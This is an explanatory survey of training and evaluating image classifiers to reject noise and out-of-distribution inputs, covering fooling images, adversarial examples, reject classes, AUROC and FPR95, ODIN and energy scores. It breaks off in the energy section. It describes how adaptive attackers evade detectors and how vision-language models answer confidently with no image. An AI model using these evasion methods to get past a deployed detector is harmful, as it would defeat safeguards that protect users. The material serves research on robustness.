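# Training image classifiers to reject noise and other inputs outside their training data

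## Why a classifier gives an answer when shown noise

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Researchers mostly compare classifiers on public collections of labelled pictures. MNIST contains images of the ten handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and the usual version of ImageNet has a thousand labels. Convolutional neural networks became the standard classifiers after 2012. They are usually right on pictures like the ones they were trained on. On other pictures, even pure static, they still return a label, often with high confidence.

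The defect matters wherever nobody controls the inputs. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier to which users upload selfies. The classifier should reject the selfies, but it labels each one as a dish. This happens because designers make what the paper calls the closed-world assumption, which is that every future picture will come from the same distribution as the training pictures.

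An input is in-distribution if it comes from that source and shows one of the known classes. Any other input is out-of-distribution (OOD), whether it is static or a sharp photograph of something outside those classes. Declining to name a class is called rejection, or abstention. It is fairly easy to train a network to reject one particular kind of OOD input, but much less clear whether it will then reject kinds it was not trained on.

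### From pixels to probabilities

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels reaches the network as 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products, so a filter whose weights match an edge produces a large sum wherever that edge occurs. Later layers do the same to the sums from earlier layers and so respond to larger patterns. Pooling layers in between shrink the result, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. These layers produce a list of features, and the last layer computes one weighted sum of them for each class. These sums, called class scores or logits, can be any number, positive or negative.

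The softmax function then turns the K logits z_1, …, z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest, 0.67, is the network's confidence.

Subtracting 10 from every logit gives −8, −9 and −10. The probabilities are again 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, because the common factor cancels in the fraction. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a logit of −8 does not by itself indicate weak evidence for the class. The probabilities must sum to one, so evidence against every class cannot lower them all, and a network trained only on known classes has no output that means "none of these".

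A classifier could signal doubt by spreading the probability evenly, at 0.1 for each of ten classes. That requires nearly equal logits, because the exponential in the softmax function magnifies the differences between them. Multiplying the logits 2, 1 and 0 by five, for example, raises the confidence from 0.67 to 0.993. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute much of the overconfidence they measured to this fast growth, and note that out-of-distribution inputs seldom produce an even spread. Ordinary training doesn't encourage an even spread either. Every training image has a label from the list, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of that label, so the network's output for noise is a by-product of learning to label those images.

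A classifier has to choose some label even for noise, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that it often does so with high confidence because it is too linear. Designers build networks largely from linear pieces because these are easy to train, and a linear function keeps growing as the input moves away from the data. The gaps between logits can therefore be very large far from any training picture, which was later proved for one common family of networks. To test their explanation, they drew 1,000 images of 3,072 Gaussian random values each and fed them to a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, counting an error whenever any class received a probability above 0.5. The error rate was 93.4%, at an average confidence of 84.4%. The network labeled about half of these errors as frogs and none as airplanes or ships.

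Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST experiments help to separate the effect of the forced choice from that of linearity. A network with a softmax output gave a confident label to 98.35% of the noise images. When they replaced softmax with ten independent yes-or-no outputs, all of which can be near zero at once, the figure fell to 68%. A radial basis function network, whose output falls towards zero with distance from a learned centre, made no errors on noise, though they concede that such units generalise poorly. These networks were small by today's standards, but the comparison suggests that allowing a network to reject every class solves only part of the problem.

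### Four kinds of input

The literature tests rejection on several kinds of picture, and results for one kind often do not carry over to another.

A random noise image has pixels drawn at random, independently of any network. The static that the classifier labeled a frog is an example.

A fooling image is also unrecognisable to people, but someone has optimised it so that a classifier labels it with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune coined the term in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). They evolved a pattern with red stitching on a white background that an ImageNet network classified as a baseball with at least 99.6% confidence.

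Ordinary photographs can show objects that are not on the classifier's list. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) shows a photograph of rocks that a network also classified as a baseball.

An adversarial example is a real picture of a known class that has been changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it. In an example from Bendale and Boult, nearly invisible changes to a photograph of a hammerhead shark made the network label it "scuba diver".

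Static and fooling images differ in how they are made. Goodfellow and colleagues took Gaussian static and moved it one small step in the direction that raised the probability of a chosen class. A person would still see only static, but the single step succeeded 75.3% of the time, averaged over the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

Adversarial examples differ from noise and unknown objects because they have a correct label. An altered photo of a shark still shows a shark. Yang and colleagues therefore classify them as covariate shift, in which the appearance changes but the label does not, and classify unknown objects as semantic shift, in which the category itself is new. A network can respond properly to the altered shark by naming it or by declining to answer, but the only proper response to static is to decline.

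Rejecting noise is easy to confuse with recognising a real object under added noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, add Gaussian noise to photographs and assume that the correct label stays the same. A network that rejected every grainy photograph would do well on static but fail their test.

Reliance on scenery is a separate but related problem. A network that has learned to name starfish partly from the blue water around them may miss a starfish on a kitchen table, which is a known object and should get its label. The starfish image evolved by Nguyen and colleagues hints at this reliance, since it contains the blue of the sea as well as the orange of the animal. The same habit could lead a network to find a starfish in a photograph of empty water. But the fault lies in which evidence the network uses for a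 class, and a network could learn to reject all static and still rely on scenery.

### Two ways to reject

The simpler way is to set a threshold τ on a detection score s(x), returning the label for input x if s(x) ≥ τ and abstaining otherwise. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the classifier's confidence as the score, which requires no change to the network. Ten years later, Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, still treat confidence as the standard baseline for predicting a classifier's failures.

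Bendale and Boult object that a threshold of this kind rejects uncertain predictions, which is different from rejecting unknown classes. In their experience, only a small fraction of unknown objects receive a low probability. Shin and Kim add a geometric reason for caution. In one network they study, the last layer receives 768 features, and confidence reduces these to one number. At any given input, a small change to the features in one direction changes that number, while small changes in the other 767 directions leave it almost unchanged. Shin and Kim are concerned with mistakes on known classes, but the geometry is the same for any input. An error made with high confidence passes the threshold.

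The second way is to give the network an extra output, a reject class, which papers also call a background, dustbin or rubbish class. In the oldest version, which Goodfellow and colleagues describe, the extra logit is a constant. If that constant is 0 and the other logits are −8, −9 and −10, as above, the reject class gets 99.95% of the probability, so the overall level of the scores matters again. A constant logit doesn't help with static that drives another logit far above zero, however, so designers usually train the reject class on negative examples, which they then have to choose. Bendale and Boult accept that one can always train an "other" class on the uninteresting things one has thought of, but point out that nobody can train on all possible unknown objects.

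Both methods also reject some genuine pictures. Shin and Kim describe this tradeoff in terms of coverage, the share of inputs the system accepts, and risk, the error rate among those it accepts. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and is meant to lower risk. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends heavily on how rare bad inputs are. If one in a thousand uploads to a service is junk and the threshold rejects 5% of genuine pictures, the service will reject about fifty genuine pictures for every piece of junk it catches, even if it catches all the junk.

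### AUROC and FPR95

A detector that rejects every input also rejects all the noise, so the rejection rate on noise alone is not much use for comparing methods. Most papers report two other numbers.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores as more familiar than a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input. It is 0.5 for a score that carries no information and 1 for perfect separation. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower values are better.

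Suppose that four known images receive confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and four noise images receive 0.97, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. These form sixteen pairs of one known image and one noise image. The known image at 0.99 has a higher confidence than all four noise images, and each of the other three has a higher confidence than every noise image except the one at 0.97. The known image therefore has the higher confidence in 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 13 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 13/16, or about 0.81.

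For FPR95 one has to pick a threshold:

| Threshold | Known images accepted | Noise images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.90 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.60 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.45 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

With only four known images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them. The highest threshold that does so is 0.60, which also accepts one of the four noise images, so FPR95 is 25%. That image scored 0.97, and a threshold high enough to reject it would also reject three of the four known images.

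A change in one image's score can move the two measures by very different amounts. If the lowest-scoring known image scored 0.35 instead of 0.60, AUROC would fall from 13/16 to 11/16, while FPR95 would triple from 25% to 75%.

Both numbers depend only on the order of the confidences, not on how high they are. This explains how Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 network could give Gaussian noise an average confidence of 77% and still have an AUROC of 97%, since real pictures mostly scored even higher. Their CIFAR-100 network, which has a hundred classes to choose from, also averaged 77% on Gaussian noise, but its AUROC was 88%. The AUROC also varied with the type of noise. On MNIST, their fully connected network had an AUROC of 90% for Gaussian noise and 99% for uniform noise.

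### When someone chooses the input

All of these figures are averages over a fixed set of test images. They are the right measure if future inputs will resemble the test set and nobody is trying to get past the detector. But an adversary can choose which images to send. In the worked example, he needs only the noise image that scored 0.97, and he can send it repeatedly.

A classifier that does well on average against random noise may still be easy for an adversary to fool, even if the images that fool it are rare. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compares the smallest change to an image that alters its label with the size of change needed in a random direction. For an image of d numbers, the random change must be roughly √d times as large, or about 55 times for CIFAR-10, provided that the boundary between classes does not curve too sharply. Random noise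 moves an image almost entirely parallel to the boundary, so a classifier can withstand a lot of noise even when a very small change in the right direction would alter the label.

Ford and colleagues calculated that if a linear classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 picture, where the noise typically moves the picture by a distance of 5.54, it must also misclassify some picture at a distance of only 0.23 from the original. They found that real networks came close to this prediction.

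They also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that assumes nothing about the classifier and applies directly to static. If a detector wrongly accepts 1% of Gaussian static whose values have standard deviation σ, then at least half of all such static images lie within 2.33σ of one that it accepts. A typical static image of CIFAR-10 size has length 55σ, so this distance is about 4% of that length. If better training cuts the acceptance rate tenfold, to 0.1%, the guaranteed distance grows only to 3.09σ. The theorem does not establish how easily an attacker can find the accepted image, but he can use the network's gradient to search for it.

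Even an average score is hard to define for adversarial examples, so Bendale and Boult left them out of their experiments. Their method would probably reject an image of a shark altered to be classified as a baseball, but accept a hammerhead altered to be classified as a great white. The score would therefore depend on which alterations they chose to generate, and they knew of no meaningful distribution to draw them from.

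A defence can fail against attacks that its designers did not use in training, so claims about a defence need to specify the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues reported two early examples. In the first, they trained a network until it made no errors on Gaussian static, with no loss of accuracy on clean pictures, but static altered by a single gradient step still fooled it. In the second, they trained digit classifiers on pictures with random noise added, then attacked them with small changes computed from the gradient. The noise training gave almost no protection. Error rates on the attacked pictures were 86.2% and 90.4% for two types of noise, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Training on the gradient attack itself reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

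In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence, including its rejection rule. If the rule is a threshold of 0.9 on confidence, he keeps altering the image after the label changes, until the confidence passes 0.9. If there is a reject class, he lowers its logit while raising another. An attack can be unseen without being adaptive, as when someone tests a new defence on fooling images made years earlier against a different network. Such a test takes little effort, but it tends to make the defence look stronger than it is. Bendale and Boult's method checks the pattern of scores across classes. A photo of a real hammerhead also raises the scores of other sharks, and fooling images usually fail to reproduce this pattern. An attacker who knows about the check can try to match the pattern as well. Bendale and Boult reply that he would have to keep 999 other scores in proportion,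 and they hope that any image that did so would also look like the real thing to a person.

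## 2014 to 2015: fooling images and the first attempt to train them away

Nguyen and colleagues ran an evolutionary search that rewarded images for raising a classifier's confidence. They had hoped to evolve pictures that people would recognise, but the search produced mostly visual static and abstract patterns. The classifiers were often as confident about these as about real photographs. Nguyen and colleagues then trained the network to put such images in a separate class. This training failed to fix the problem on handwritten digits but seemed to work on ImageNet.

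### How the images evolve

The experiments used two convolutional networks. LeNet, which classifies MNIST digits, had an error rate of 0.94%. AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, mislabeled 42.6% of new ones.

The search algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps an archive of the image that has so far received the highest confidence for each class. At each step, it picks an archived image at random, alters it randomly and runs the result through the network. The new image replaces the archived image for any class in which it receives higher confidence, even if its parent was archived for a different class. The algorithm needs the network's output probabilities but not its weights.

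The pixel encoding stores every pixel value separately, and evolution starts from uniform static. Each value starts with a 10% chance of changing at each mutation, and that chance halves every 1,000 generations. The evolved images still look like static.

The other encoding is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. Because one function generates the whole image, the results tend to be regular. For example, passing the horizontal coordinate through a bell curve gives left-right symmetry, and passing the vertical one through a sine wave gives repetition. Evolution alters the CPPN's nodes, connections and weights. There was good reason to expect recognisable images from this encoding, because visitors to the website Picbreeder, who breed CPPN images by picking the ones they like, had already produced images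 of objects that both people and AlexNet could often name.

Nguyen and colleagues also made images by gradient ascent, which does require the network's weights. They started from the average ImageNet picture plus faint noise and computed how each pixel affected the probability of a chosen class. They then changed all the pixels in the direction that raised that probability, and repeated the process until the confidence reached 99.99%. The results were mostly unrecognisable. Adding a penalty on large pixel values produced images with more recognisable features, and the average confidence was still 98.6%.

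### What the classifiers accepted

LeNet was very easy to fool. With either encoding, the median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations, though the CPPN images did contain hints of the digits, such as vertical bars for a 1.

The pixel encoding did much worse on ImageNet. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the thousand classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image with at least 99% confidence. CPPN images reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs that it labels correctly is 86.7%, so a threshold that accepted half of those photographs would also accept the best CPPN image for more than half of the classes.

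Many of the CPPN images repeat one motif. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly, which suggests that it was adding up evidence from parts with little regard for how they fit together. Dogs and cats were the hardest classes to imitate because ImageNet has many breeds of each. The network therefore had more training pictures of these animals, and an image had to score high for one breed without scoring high for similar breeds.

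The low figure for static depended on how long the search ran. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiment on AlexNet in *SPOOF* and got a median of 25.89% with the original budget of about 8,000 queries per class, and 99.91% with 50,000 queries. They also attacked ViT-B/16, a newer classifier that uses a transformer instead of convolutions, and evolved static reached 95.08% with the original budget.

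### Retraining with a class for fooling images

For the retraining experiment, Nguyen and colleagues evolved CPPN images against a trained network, added them to the training set as a new class, and trained a second network on the enlarged set. They then evolved new images against the second network, and could repeat the process any number of times, adding each batch to that class. Half of each batch came from the first generation of a run and half from the last, so the class contained crude early patterns as well as finished ones.

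On MNIST, they first added 6,000 fooling images to the training set, about as many as there are of each digit, and then 1,000 more in each later round. They trained fifteen networks in succession, counting the original. By the end, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, and the error rate on real digits had stayed close to 1%. New images still fooled the retrained networks, with a median confidence of 97.42% for the second network and 99.15% for the fifteenth. Median confidence dipped to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but each time it rose back above 97% with the next network.

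On ImageNet, they retrained once, adding a 1,001st class of 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as the roughly 1,300 in an ordinary class. Without this imbalance, retraining did not prevent fooling. With it, the median confidence for newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while the error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. However, confidence could still be high in some classes despite the low median, and an adversary may need only one such class.

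Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the two datasets gave different results because CPPN images are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. To test what the retrained network had learned, they showed it 70 recognisable images from Picbreeder, unlike any CPPN images it had seen. It put 45 of them in the fooling class. They count these as correct answers, since CPPNs did produce the pictures, and conclude that the network had learned features common to all such images. But people could recognise the objects in these pictures, so the extra class was detecting a style of drawing rather than the absence of a recognisable object.

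They tested the retrained networks only with CPPN images, although they also had methods for making evolved static and gradient-ascent images. The fall to 11.7% therefore shows resistance only to CPPN images produced by the same search as before.

Gupta and colleagues filled part of this gap eleven years later. They fine-tuned AlexNet, ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network, with fooling images as an extra class. They then tested the networks with CPPN images, evolved static and their own attack, SPOOF. SPOOF starts from a black canvas, changes one colour value of one random pixel at a time, and keeps each change that raises the network's confidence in the target class. Most of the canvas stays black. The table gives the median confidence over the thousand classes before and after retraining.

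| Attack | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN images | 90.81% → 83.97% | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.48% → 75.42% |
| Evolved static | 99.91% → 99.72% | 79.51% → 2.60% | 99.49% → 99.95% |
| SPOOF | 96.85% → 97.24% | 98.02% → 99.72% | 99.61% → 99.99% |

Retraining clearly worked only for ResNet-50 against evolved static, and SPOOF still exceeded 99% on the retrained network. SPOOF had 150,000 queries per class after retraining, up from 50,000, so retraining may have slowed it. The large drop that Nguyen and colleagues saw on AlexNet did not recur. Differences in how the two groups retrained may explain some of that, but the 2014 result now looks fragile.

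An extra class can also fail when the attacker's method stays the same and only its settings change. In *AdvFoolGen*, Ding, Thakur and Li (2020) trained a generator network that compresses a photograph and a layer of faint noise, then decodes them into a distorted picture. The training objective keeps the picture fairly close to the original and pushes the classifier towards the two classes to which it assigns the lowest probability. The results fall between adversarial examples and fooling images, because the distortion is obvious but the colours and some of the shapes survive.

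Ding and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 5,000 of these pictures as an eleventh class. It recognised about 95% of such pictures in testing, but its accuracy on real images fell from 92.42% to 88.05%. When they attacked it again, between 27.3% and 58.1% of the pictures escaped the extra class, depending on the stage of training from which the generator came. They explain this by showing that the generator's output changes from one stage to the next, so a network trained on one batch does not reliably recognise another. This is a strict test of the defence, because any answer other than the eleventh class counts as a success for the attack, even if the network still calls a distorted frog a frog.

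Nguyen and colleagues also tried combining networks as a defence. They averaged the confidences of three networks with different architectures and evolved CPPN images against the average. This made the search harder but did not stop it. After 4,000 generations, the median confidence was 65.2%, and 231 classes had an image with a confidence of at least 90%.

### Two explanations

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the problem to the classifiers being discriminative, meaning that they learn p(y|X), the probability of a label y given a picture X. A discriminative classifier only has to place boundaries between the classes, and these boundaries divide up the whole space of possible pictures. Each class gets a region far larger than its training examples fill. A search can move deep into that region, away from every boundary, where confidence is high and there are no real pictures.

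A generative model, by contrast, learns the joint probability p(y, X), which also gives p(X), the probability of the image itself. One could then ignore a confident label when p(X) was low. No generative model of 2014 could handle ImageNet, so the idea went untested until later work on density models took it up.

The other explanation is near-linearity, and Goodfellow and colleagues show with a short calculation how large its effect can be. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum w·x of n pixel values, and an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. The best change adds ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every pixel with a negative one. If the average size of a weight is m, the score rises by εmn. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 and changes of 0.1, the rise is 7.84, enough to turn an even split between two classes into a confidence of 99.96%. The rise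 grows with the number of pixels even though no single pixel changes much. The same arithmetic applies to static. There the attacker has no original picture to stay close to, so the changes can be as large as the pixel range permits.

Their appendix on "rubbish class" examples tests this with the Gaussian static described earlier, which fooled their deep networks more than 90% of the time. Softmax regression, which has no hidden layers, gave a confident label to 59.8% of the static images, so the fault does not require depth. The errors were spread very unevenly across classes. Of the static images that fooled the deep MNIST network, 45.3% were classified as 5s and none as 8s. The success rate of their single gradient step towards a chosen class varied just as much. On CIFAR-10, the step worked every time for frogs and trucks, but only 24.7% of the time for airplanes.

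They concluded that evolution was unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet, and that the elaborate patterns in the CPPN images came from the search method. Images without such patterns can also fool a network, and the later success of evolved static in fooling AlexNet supports their conclusion.

The explanations are compatible, and Nguyen and colleagues cite the linearity argument in support of their own. If networks trained on the same pictures all resemble one linear classifier, as Goodfellow and colleagues suggest, fooling images should also carry over from one network to another. They do so only partly, so some of what the search exploits is specific to the network under attack. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64.4% of the images evolved against either one, but both copies were at least 99% confident on only 6.1%. About one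 image in five kept its label between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different architecture.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether generative training helps. They attacked a generative model that classified digits with an error rate of 0.88%, and small gradient-based changes to the images raised the error rate to 97.5%. This is evidence against the idea that generative training alone makes labels reliable. They measured only the labels, so the result does not show whether rejecting pictures with a low p(X) would work.

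The linear account assumes that a network is linear around a given picture, which *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts. The paper describes a method for finding exactly where a network changes from one linear piece to another along a line between two pictures. There were many such changes even within a small distance of a real picture, and more in the direction of the gradient attack than in random directions. This result has less bearing on static, because static lies far from any real picture and the linear account's claim there is about how scores grow over long distances.

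### Changing the network instead of the training data

If linear pieces cause the problem, a more strongly curved function might cure it. Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, tried this on MNIST. In outline, their network compares a picture with 2,000 learned patterns, passes each match x through the function below, and adds up the results for each class:

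F_n(x) = x^n if x ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

The power n controls how strongly the best match dominates. If one pattern matches half as well as another, it contributes a quarter as much at n = 2 and less than a billionth as much at n = 30. At low powers the network learns fragments that several digits share, while at high powers most of its patterns look like whole digits, and an image has to resemble one of them to raise a class score.

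Krotov and Hopfield started from Gaussian noise and followed the gradient towards each digit. At n = 2 and n = 3, this produced speckled images that the network classified as digits. At n = 20 and n = 30, it produced readable digits. Test error rose only slightly, from 1.51% at n = 2 to 1.80% at n = 30. Speckled images made with the low-power networks also failed to fool the high-power ones.

This result is unusual because the search for a fooling image ended at an image that was no longer a fooling one. But it comes from one kind of search on small, centred digits, for which a couple of thousand whole-digit templates can be enough, and photographs vary far more. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, calls the related claim about adversarial examples empirically unsupported, and *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) points out that high-power networks still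 misclassify adversarial examples made against them. Krotov and Hopfield would answer that such examples look like a blend of two digits, so a person might misread them too.

### Fooling images for CLIP

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) scores pictures against captions instead of a fixed list of classes. It turns each picture and caption into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and scores the pair by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. A search engine can use this to return the pictures that score highest for a query. The cosine ignores the length of the embeddings and cannot exceed 1, so scores growing without limit cannot explain why an image fools CLIP.

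Such images exist nonetheless. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for a single image that would match many captions at once. At each step they found the caption with the lowest score and changed the image to raise that score. For the titles of ten famous paintings, the real paintings scored about 0.3 and random noise between 0.13 and 0.18. One optimised image, unrecognisable to a person, scored about 0.54 for every title. Another image, optimised for 25 ImageNet classes, outscored 99.92% of the real photographs of those classes and an average of 87.3% of photographs across the other 975 classes.

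A threshold that separates plain noise from real paintings would therefore accept the optimised image. A second threshold could reject scores too high for a real painting, but Freiberger and colleagues also made an image without access to the weights, and it scored about 0.33, close to the highest score among the real paintings.

They trace the weakness to the modality gap, the separation between CLIP's image embeddings and its caption embeddings. Because of this gap, even a good match scores only about 0.3, and an artificial image might come closer to the captions than real pictures can. To test this, they shifted the two sets of embeddings towards each other. The image that had outscored 99.92% of photographs then outscored only 3.2%. A new image optimised against the shifted model outscored 63.2%, so the shift weakened the attack without removing it.

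They also trained a separate network to detect fooling images made by subtly altering photographs, and it was right 99.01% of the time. The training and test images came from the same process, so this figure doesn't measure how well the detector would handle fooling images made another way.

The modality gap cannot be the whole explanation. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) ran the one-pixel-at-a-time search from a white canvas against models that produce embeddings. Changing about 0.3% of the canvas's colour values made OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, rank the intended caption first among 1,000 for 94.1% of targets. They then attacked DINOv3, which learns from pictures alone and so has no gap between pictures and text. The target was the average embedding of a class's real photographs, and the search succeeded for 85.8% of classes. The older idea that real pictures fill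 only a small part of the available space covers both cases.

### Vision-language models shown noise, or nothing

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and replies in words, so it can say that the picture shows nothing without needing a special output for rejection. The tests below used random, blank, missing or surreal pictures, so they are milder than an attack with images optimised to fool the model.

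In *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (2024), researchers gave models Gaussian noise as the image and asked questions whose correct answer was "no". The models did well when asked directly whether an object was present. They were right about 70% of the time on questions about an object's location, but only about 15% of the time on questions about visual context. The researchers also found that attention to the image was close to zero in one model, LLaVA-1.5, while it generated its answer. This suggests a different cause from those proposed in 2014, because the model may be getting most of its answer from the words of the question.

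More recent models do the same. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) asked models which of four things was visible in an image, but attached no image. GPT-5 in its thinking mode chose a person's arm, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a purple and white striped wall. Each is a single answer, and the question offered no way to decline, much as softmax offers none. But adding that option does not always help. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) removed either the picture or the sound from videos and included "None of the above" among the choices, and the model still named a class in more than 95% of trials. It could guess from whichever remained, so this is partly a failure to keep sight and sound separate.

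*VisionTrap* (2025) tested models on unanswerable questions about surreal images. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini often justified an answer by pointing to a resemblance or a pattern, while PaliGemma, a smaller model, mostly replied that it had not been trained to answer the question. This stock refusal is safe, but it is poor evidence that the model detected anything odd about the image.

Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirages" for confident answers that a model gives without a picture. *Mirage Probes* (2026) reports that they found such answers are often correct, and that they suspect the same mechanism operates when a picture is present. If so, a correct answer about a real photograph would not show that the model had used the photograph.

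## 2016 onwards: rejection without negative examples

A reject class needs negative examples, and the fooling images of 2014 turned out to be poor ones. The alternative is to train the classifier as usual and compute a detection score from its outputs or internal features. The threshold can be set using only known images, so in principle nobody has to guess what unfamiliar inputs will look like, but several of these methods have settings that their designers tuned on unfamiliar images.

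### Confidence as the score

The simplest score is the classifier's maximum softmax probability, or confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel used as their baseline. Their MNIST classifier averaged 91% confidence on Gaussian noise, compared with 86% on the real digits it misclassified. Accepting every input with at least 90% confidence would let in a lot of noise. Their CIFAR-100 classifier averaged 77% on Gaussian noise and 56% on photographs of scenes.

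The plain-confidence baseline can fail almost completely on noise. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) compared it with their own method, ODIN, on several convolutional networks. The table gives FPR95, first for plain confidence and then for ODIN. The scenes are photographs shrunk to CIFAR size.

| Network and known classes | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Scenes |
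|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 12.3% → 0.0% | 23.5% → 0.0% | 33.6% → 3.8% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 95.4% → 0.2% | 88.3% → 0.5% | 83.3% → 44.0% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.3% → 0.0% | 1.6% → 0.0% | 35.0% → 17.6% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 99.2% → 1.0% | 98.2% → 0.1% | 82.2% → 56.5% |
| Wide ResNet-40-4, 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | 99.7% → 10.7% | 99.7% → 48.6% | 79.1% → 51.2% |

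With plain confidence and a threshold that accepted 95% of real pictures, Wide ResNet-28-10 accepted 0.3% of Gaussian noise when trained on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% when trained on CIFAR-100. A network with a hundred classes is unsure about many real pictures, so the threshold had to be low, and nearly all the noise scored above it. The AUROC for CIFAR-100 was still 84.3%, because most real pictures scored higher than the noise.

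### ODIN: temperature and a small push

ODIN also uses a softmax probability as its score, but changes the calculation in two ways. The first is to divide every logit by a temperature T before applying softmax:

S_k(x; T) = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

Ordinary softmax uses T = 1, and Liang and colleagues tried values up to 1,000. At T = 1,000, all the probabilities are close to 1/K, so the score no longer resembles a confidence. Ranking inputs by score is still informative, because the score now depends almost entirely on the average gap between the largest logit and the others.

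Suppose a classifier is trained to recognise dogs, cats and trucks. For those classes, in that order, it gives a photograph of a dog the logits 10, 9 and 0, and a noise image the logits 6, 2 and 2. Its confidence is 0.73 for the dog and 0.96 for the noise, because the dog looks rather like a cat, while the noise image's highest logit is well above the other two. The average gap between the highest logit and the others is 5.5 for the dog and 4 for the noise. At T = 1,000 the dog therefore has the higher score, 0.33455 against 0.33422. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real network. For an image of a dog, the dog logit was close to the cat logit and far above the truck logit, while for an unfamiliar image the lower logits were close together.

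The second change is to nudge the image before scoring it:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

Here S is the largest of the probabilities, and ∇ₓ gives its rate of change with each pixel value. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same gradient step for a different purpose; here it raises the score of the label that the network already scores highest. For small ε, the logarithm of the score rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values. That sum tends to be larger for known images, so the step raises their scores more than those of unfamiliar images.

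ODIN rejected nearly all noise in four of the five cases in the table. It helped much less with unfamiliar photographs, and least with new classes of object similar to those in the training data. When Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and tested it on the other 20, ODIN reduced FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%. On Gaussian noise, the same network's FPR95 fell from 98.5% to 1.2%. Success at rejecting noise is therefore very weak evidence that a method will reject unknown objects.

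Liang and colleagues chose T and ε for each unfamiliar dataset, including the noise, by minimising FPR95 on 1,000 held-out images from that dataset. They say that the choice of tuning images seems unimportant, but *Generalized ODIN* (2020) treats the dependence on them as a defect, because it gives the method a separate ε for every test set. It proposes a search for ε that uses no unfamiliar images. Tuning on unfamiliar inputs is impossible if nobody knows in advance what they will be. Even after tuning on uniform noise, one network still accepted 48.6% of it.

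### Energy

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep it by using the logarithm of the softmax denominator as the score. With T = 1, the negative energy is:

−E(x) = log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The detector rejects an image if this number is too low. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 2.41, and logits of −8, −9 and −10 give −7.59, although the confidence is 0.67 in both cases. The dog and the noise image from above now change places:

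| Input | Logits | Confidence | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 10, 9, 0 | 0.73 | 10.31 |
| Noise image | 6, 2, 2 | 0.96 | 6.04 |

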